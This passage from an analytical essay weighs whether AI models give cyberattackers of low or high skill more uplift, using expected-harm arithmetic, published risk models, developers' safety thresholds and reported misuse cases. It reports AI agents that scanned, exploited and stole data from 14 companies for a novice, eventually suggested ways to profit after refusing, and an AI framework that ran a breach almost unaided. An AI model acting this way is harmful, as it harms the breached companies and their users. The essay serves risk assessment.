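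The opposing case is that skilled groups do the worst damage, and that getting into a computer is only part of how they do it. They know how to collect a ransom, stay hidden or shut down industrial equipment, while a novice who gets in may not know what to do next. Experts can also use any improvement immediately because they already have targets and a routine.

Murray and colleagues describe scenarios with very different stakes. At the low end, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 redirects a company's invoice payments. One real fraud of this kind involved $470,000. Near the high end, a state-backed group aims to cut off a large part of the US electricity grid and cause billions of dollars in losses. A $2 billion loss would equal more than 4,000 of those frauds, so even a slight increase in the probability of such an attack could add more expected harm than a great many new amateurs.

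### When the answer flips

Both arguments can use the same formula:

expected harm = attackers × attempts × success rate × harm per success

The next table uses invented figures for one year.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20,000 | 200 |
| Attempts by each | 5 | 10 |
| Success rate without AI | 1% | 20% |
| Success rate with AI | 5% | 25% |
| Harm per success | $20,000 | $500,000 |
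| Expected harm without AI | $20 million | $200 million |
| Expected harm with AI | $100 million | $250 million |
| Harm added by AI | $80 million | $50 million |

Experts cause most of the harm with or without AI, but the novices' gain adds more harm than the experts' gain does. Comparing the groups in percentage points would rank the experts' gain higher, since experts gained 5 points and novices 4.

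Changing any row could change which group's gain adds more harm. The experts' gain would add more if AI raised their success rate above 28 per cent, if each of their successes cost more than $800,000, or if each novice success cost less than $12,500. If AI also let each expert make 12 attempts a year instead of 10, it would add $100 million of harm through experts, more than through novices. But if it also drew in another 10,000 novices, the harm it added through novices would rise to $130 million, again more than through experts.

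A trial can estimate success rates, at least on practice machines, and its timings give some idea of how many more attempts people could make. Estimates of the number of attackers and the harm per success have to come from other sources.

### Risk models for nine kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues estimate all four quantities for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages) to state espionage. They call a rise in the success rate "efficacy uplift" and a rise in the total number of attacks "volume uplift", and define both as ratios:

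efficacy uplift = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts with AI) / (attackers × attempts without AI)

In the worked example, novices have an efficacy uplift of 5. If AI also draws in 10,000 more of them, their volume uplift is 1.5. Together, the two uplifts multiply the novices' expected harm by 7.5, from $20 million to $150 million. Murray and colleagues use logarithms to compare the contributions of quantities that multiply. By that method, the higher success rate accounts for about 80 per cent of that growth and the new recruits for 20 per cent.

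Murray and colleagues find that AI does not consistently favour either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers. They estimate that the AI of late 2025 increases harm in seven of their nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, and reduces it in top-level state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. They also look for "target uplift", the ability to attack bigger or better-defended victims. In their ransomware models, AI increases the number of attackers who target small companies but hardly changes the number who target large ones.

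These figures are estimates, and most came from a language model. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the others, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than the simulated ones, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The fall in state espionage is also partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowered the average. The absence of a pattern by skill may therefore reflect the estimating method more than how hackers benefit from AI.

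Murray and colleagues also assume in their models that attackers can fully use the AI's dangerous capabilities, and they leave out any improvement in defence. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their framework is still useful because it shows which guesses a trial could replace. A randomised trial could measure how much AI raises an amateur's success at a particular step, but not how many amateurs there will be.

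### How developers' thresholds treat skill

AI developers publish safety frameworks with thresholds, which are capabilities or outcomes that call for further tests or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the thresholds of six of its members in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It concludes that the frameworks mostly concern help to low-skilled attackers and generally have no threshold for highly skilled groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm.

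The thresholds themselves, as of January 2026, are more varied than that. This table simplifies them.

| Developer | Attackers named | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled people | Help them discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them |
| Microsoft, "High" level | People of low to medium skill | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
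| Microsoft, "Critical" level | Low-skilled people, or well-resourced experts | Help the first to exploit major vulnerabilities, or the second to attack hardened targets in new ways |
| Anthropic | None | Greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | None | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | None | Break into a well-protected company network automatically, among other outcomes |
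| OpenAI, "High" level | None | Remove bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |

Of the six developers, only Microsoft names experts in its thresholds. Four name no skill group, so help to either novices or experts could count towards some of their thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to the harm calculation above, because it refers to expected harm and doesn't specify who causes it. Meta's threshold for company networks requires automation, which a developer can test without recruiting participants.

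Human trials are most relevant to Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds, which specify how skilled the attacker is. A trial still could not settle whether a model had crossed them. The Forum accepts that developers have to judge for themselves what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help. Nobody has said whether the 18-point gain among RAND's novices would qualify, and finishing an easy practice chain is far less demanding than carrying out a destructive attack.

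The Forum also leaves open whether to count small gains across a population of novices or only help that lets one attacker carry out a very large attack. That choice could determine whether a model crosses a threshold. In the worked example, AI adds $80 million of harm through 4,000 extra novice successes, each of which would look minor on its own.

### Whether attackers adopt what works

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) object that capability tests leave out two parts of risk: whether attackers will adopt AI, and how much harm they will do with it. Adoption depends on whether AI cuts costs, allows more attacks at once, is easy to use and helps attackers avoid defences. Harm depends on who the users are, whether the method is new, and whether AI lets more people attack.

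Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models can write convincing phishing emails, and ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing reports between 2022 and 2023. Another organisation's count fell suddenly in 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing AI-written emails are would measure the wrong skill.

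This evidence is limited because complaints to the FBI are a rough guide to how many phishing emails people send, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt AI. Swanda also worked on the nine risk models, in which amateur phishing has the largest increase. The simulated experts in that work credited AI with personalising emails and researching victims as well as writing.

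The objection applies to human trials as well as to benchmarks. RAND gave its participants AI models, but real attackers have to decide whether a model is worth using, and their decisions may depend on skill. A gang with a profitable routine has little reason to change it, unlike a beginner. But skilled people may hear about new tools sooner. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company teams, agent accounts were concentrated among the highest-ranked teams. If novices gained more in a trial but experts adopted AI faster, the trial alone would poorly predict which group would do more damage.

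### Reported misuse by novices and experts

The best-documented low-skilled attacker breached at least 14 companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he put AI agents on someone else's server. The owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded his files and gave them to researchers at OALABS, who studied more than 1,000 of his sessions with the agents.

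The man's instructions were often as vague as "recon this", and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. He also showed his inexperience by once asking Claude to help with his résumé, which contained his full name, location and LinkedIn profile. There is no sign in the logs that he made any money. The agents refused most often when he asked how to profit from the stolen data, though he eventually got a list of suggestions. His case supports the first view because a beginner got into many companies, but it also lends some support to the second, since getting in may not have been enough to make money.

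When an AI agent carries out most of an attack, the attack's sophistication is no longer good evidence of the attacker's skill. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used agents to breach more than 100 company websites. A month later, IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) described an AI framework that built and ran an attack in under six hours and stole thousands of logins.

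Established groups have had mixed results with AI. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports on an 11 November talk by Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint. She said that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, but that some groups relied on it so heavily that their attacks got worse. Proofpoint often finds malicious software that does not work, or that does something quite different from what the comments in its code describe. One group, TA4903, used to impersonate US government bodies convincingly. Since it adopted AI, its emails have often not matched their subject lines, and some have had no text.

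Larson also described BlueMoon, a chain of browser exploits that Proofpoint has linked to several state-aligned groups. Attackers used language models to write the exploits, which often malfunctioned and produced so much suspicious activity that defenders could easily spot them. So even skilled attackers may not check the code a model writes for them.

Less effective attacks can still do more harm in total. If AI cuts the success rate of a phishing campaign from 2 to 1 per cent but lets the group send three times as many emails, the number of victims rises by half. Larson's examples also don't fully support her broader claim that AI has not significantly changed the threat, because defenders recognise the use of AI most easily when it goes wrong and can't easily tell a good email written with AI from any other good email.

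### Why these cases cannot measure uplift

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would have achieved without it, and a report of a real attack shows only the first. Nobody knows what the man who breached 14 companies would have done without an agent. He might have given up, or he might have bought stolen logins and breached ten. The reports also leave out people who tried the same thing and failed, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate, even for attackers with AI.

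Published cases are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 novices and 100 experts each use AI to break into a company, and 30 of the novices but only two of the experts make a mistake that exposes how they did it. Published cases would include 15 times as many novices as experts, although the two groups were equally successful. Experts can also be overrepresented, if security companies investigate attacks by state-backed groups more thoroughly than small thefts.

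Such cases can show that something is possible and which parts of the work a person left to the AI. The logs from the 14 breaches would be a good guide to realistic prompts for a trial of novices with agents. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and threat researchers build a widely accessible database linking misuse of AI to malicious activity. Such a database could improve estimates of how many attackers use AI and how often, which trials cannot provide, but it would miss attackers whom nobody detects.

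### How far the data support RAND's recommendations

Aguirre and colleagues advise AI developers to "prevent enabling new would-be attackers" while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities. The results give some support to the first part of this advice, since novices gained more than technical participants on the easiest chain, and their gains were largest on the first questions. But the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, and a trial without expert hackers cannot show that developers should worry more about novices than about professionals. That priority depends on how many attackers there are and how much harm they do, and RAND measured neither.

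RAND's later test of an agent supports the advice more strongly. The agent solved every challenge from prompts that contained no security knowledge, which makes it a more obvious route for new attackers than a chatbot that helped a few more people finish the easiest chain. However, researchers ran the agent, not novices. Neither study directly supports the second part of the advice, to keep developing advanced capabilities. That part assumes the capabilities will also help defenders, which neither study measured.

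The advice may also be hard to follow. Novices gained most on early questions that a computer security student would also ask, so refusing to answer them would affect many people who don't intend to attack anyone. But an attack fails if any necessary phase fails, so a developer could answer basic questions and restrict help with a later phase that novices cannot manage alone. This fits another of RAND's recommendations, that researchers concentrate on measuring bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to many more successful attacks.

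RAND's advice that companies keep fixing known vulnerabilities makes sense whichever group gains more in the trial, because both novices and experts exploit them.

Aguirre and colleagues also want regulators to require developers to report how much uplift their models provide. If the rule were loosely worded, a developer that ran a trial with about 39 people in each arm could truthfully report "no significant uplift" even if novices' completion rate had risen from 30 to 48 per cent. To prevent this, regulators could ask for each skill group's completion rate in every arm, with margins of error.
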